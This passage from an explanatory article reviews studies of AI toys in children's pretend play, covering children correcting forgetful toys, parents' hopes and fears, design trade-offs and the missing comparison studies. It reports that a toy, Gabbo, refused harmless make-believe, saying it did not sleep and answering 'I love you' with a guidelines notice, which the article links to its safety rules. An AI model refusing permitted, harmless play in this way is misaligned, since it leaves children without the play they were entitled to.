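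Xiao and colleagues found 58 episodes in which a toy's behavior clearly conflicted with what a child expected. In 36 of them, the toy forgot or contradicted something about the character or the conversation. In 34 of those, children corrected or reminded the toy or restated what they wanted. One child told a toy, "Your name is Will," and later asked for its name to see whether the correction had lasted. Another had designed a fisherman character, and when the toy denied being a fisherman, the child rewrote its instructions and asked, "What about now?" Children went back to the settings in this way in only three episodes.

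The episodes made up about 8 percent of all messages. The true share of failures was probably higher, because the researchers counted a conflict only when they could see what the child had expected.

Children may have more patience with a character they have made themselves. The Washington children gave up on Grem and Grok and mocked them, while most of the ToyTalk children tried to restore the toy they had designed. But the two groups also differed in many other ways. The ToyTalk children were in class, used a computer and had lessons on catching an AI's mistakes. On one day the software was set up to insert factual errors into some replies. Children who tested a toy after such a lesson may have been doing it as schoolwork.

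The study does not establish whether writing a character first helps a child pretend. Children can also invent a toy's personality as they play, as when a boy growling for his teddy decides halfway through lunch that the bear is rude. ToyTalk also recorded only what children said to the website, so it would have missed anything they said directly to the toy.

### A play partner for tired parents

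*Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports what 10 American parents said they would want from an AI that pretended with their children. The parents had not tried such a product. They heard a short description of a chatbot, looked at storyboards of two difficult situations, and imagined the rest.

Some of their hopes were for help for themselves. Three found pretending with small children exhausting, and one said it took "a lot of mental energy to put myself in the mind of a child." Half thought AI could make playing together easier, for example by suggesting a story when a parent ran out of ideas. Others thought it could help children who found pretending or making friends difficult. This is a better argument for the toys than that they keep a child busy, since a shy child might practice being a shopkeeper with a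 toy before trying it with classmates.

One parent liked the idea of adding a chatbot to a game of make-believe with the whole family, but Gabbo did especially badly in games with several people.

Nine of the ten parents feared that AI could weaken children's relationships with people, especially if a child grew attached to it. One father complained, "You're never gonna have a conflict with your AI robot." Another parent suggested having the AI disagree with the child in a healthy way. A third thought children needed to be bored to invent new worlds, and that a toy with endless suggestions would make boredom less likely. Half the parents were against their children using such an AI at all.

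A sample of ten parents can show which hopes and fears exist, but not how common they are. Nine of the ten had a graduate or professional degree, and seven lived in households earning at least $150,000 a year.

### What a better model would change

Better technology can fix some of Gabbo's failures, and the toys will probably improve. But a toy that plays better could take over more of the game or make a child more attached to it.

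| What went wrong | What might fix it | What the fix could increase |
|---|---|---|
| Gabbo said it did not sleep | Instructions to go along with pretending | How much of the story comes from the toy |
| It answered "I love you" with a notice about guidelines | A warm, simple reply | The child's belief that it loves her |
| It took a parent's voice for the child's | Software that tells voices apart | How much the company records about the family |
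| The toys talked over children and lost the thread | Better turn-taking and memory | The time a child spends talking to the toy |
| They stayed cheerful when children insulted them | Replies that object | The impression that the toy has feelings |

A toy should be able to accept an imaginary present without a major technical advance. The ToyTalk website used a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, and it could already play the part of a scratched Lamborghini. Gabbo's refusals are therefore probably due more to the instructions and safety rules around its model, or to mishearing, than to a general inability of language models to pretend.

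There may be good reasons for those rules. Many critics want AI to be honest about what it is, and a toy that tells a three-year-old it doesn't sleep is doing that. A toy that agrees to everything could also agree that it and the child can fly off the garage roof. A sensible adult would play along with a pretend bedtime but stop the child from jumping, and she can see the child's face and the roof. To do as well, a toy would have to tell a game from a sincere question using only the child's words.

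The reply to "I love you" is harder to fix. Answering "I love you too" would be kinder and would fit most games, but it is also the claim that practitioners in the Cambridge project found most worrying. The university's report recommends limiting how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, which may mean making toys that are pleasant but somewhat reserved.

Taunting raises the same difficulty. Dangol and colleagues ask how toys might express resistance or signal discomfort, so that children get some of the feedback a playmate would give. Grok could perhaps have said that it didn't want to be thrown in the ocean. But a child who apologized to it would be responding to hurt feelings that a company had written into it. The toys Turkle called relational artifacts affected children in this way. A toy could instead say that people don't like being called such names. That would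 teach the lesson without the toy claiming to be hurt, though it might also end the game.

The effect on imagination is the most likely to grow as toys improve. Gabbo is clumsy enough that a child can ignore it, as some children ignored Arthur the talking aardvark. If it were quick and funny and could always suggest what the pirates should do next, the child would have much less reason to decide for herself. Oh and colleagues make the same point about an AI that supplies a complete storyline whenever a child pauses. They suggest that it should respond to the child's ideas with brief prompts and let her lead.

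A toy can help with pretend play without saying much. Oh and colleagues cite an observational study of 32 children aged three to seven in which sounds and visual effects helped children give objects new meanings and agree on a shared game. The sounds and effects also sometimes made quarrels worse.

Common Sense Media worries that companions that are always available and agreeable could make real relationships seem difficult by comparison. This is still a prediction, and the toys in the Cambridge and Washington studies were too frustrating to test it. Curio, which cites the Washington study on its website, accepts that design choices matter more for its toys than for "something that just sits on a shelf." It advises parents to watch how their child uses the toy.

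### The missing comparisons

Neither the Cambridge nor the Washington researchers gave a second group of children the same plush toy without a voice. Some of the 14 London children might have pretended very little with any new toy while being filmed, and others might have invented far more with a silent Gabbo. The recordings can show that a toy turned down a present, but not what the child would have done with the present otherwise.

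Most of these sessions were also first meetings, when a toy's novelty affects how children play. After a month, a child might have learned which games work with Gabbo or made it the baby in a family of ordinary toy animals, or might just as easily have stopped offering it presents. Dangol and colleagues and *A super-duper awesome pet* both call for studies that follow children over time.

Reviewers have found almost no evidence to fill the gap. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* narrowed 346 search results to seven studies of toys for children aged five and under. These studies dealt with teaching children about AI, designing toys and users' experiences, and provided little or no evidence about effects on development or mental health. According to Spichak, all seven appeared between 2019 and 2022, before large language models became common, and only one of the toys, a reading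 companion called Luka, is on sale. A broader review, *Artificial Intelligence in Early Years Education*, found that most of its 64 studies of children up to six were about language and thinking, with far fewer about social and emotional development.

*ELLA* (2026) comes closest to a longer trial with a physical device. Ten families each kept a storytelling robot for eight days. Parents chose story themes and four words their child didn't know, and the robot tried to teach the words. The trial was much longer than a single session, but the robot was meant to teach vocabulary and supplied the stories itself. At the end, each child received a photograph of themselves with the robot and a small 3D-printed ELLA, evidently because the researchers thought some children would miss it.

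Another project put a robot with a language model into family homes to help connect home and school. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) acknowledges that nobody yet understands the long-term effects of such robots on families, and that the robots might displace conversations between children and caregivers.

An experiment could compare a bad play partner with a good one without waiting for better toys. One group of children would play with a silent Gabbo and a second with Gabbo as Curio sells it. A third would play with a Gabbo voiced by a skilled adult in the next room, who could hear the game and knew how to accept an imaginary present. If the third group pretended as much as the first and talked more, the main problem would be Gabbo's poor performance. If they enjoyed themselves but left the inventing to the voice, better software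 would lead children to invent even less.
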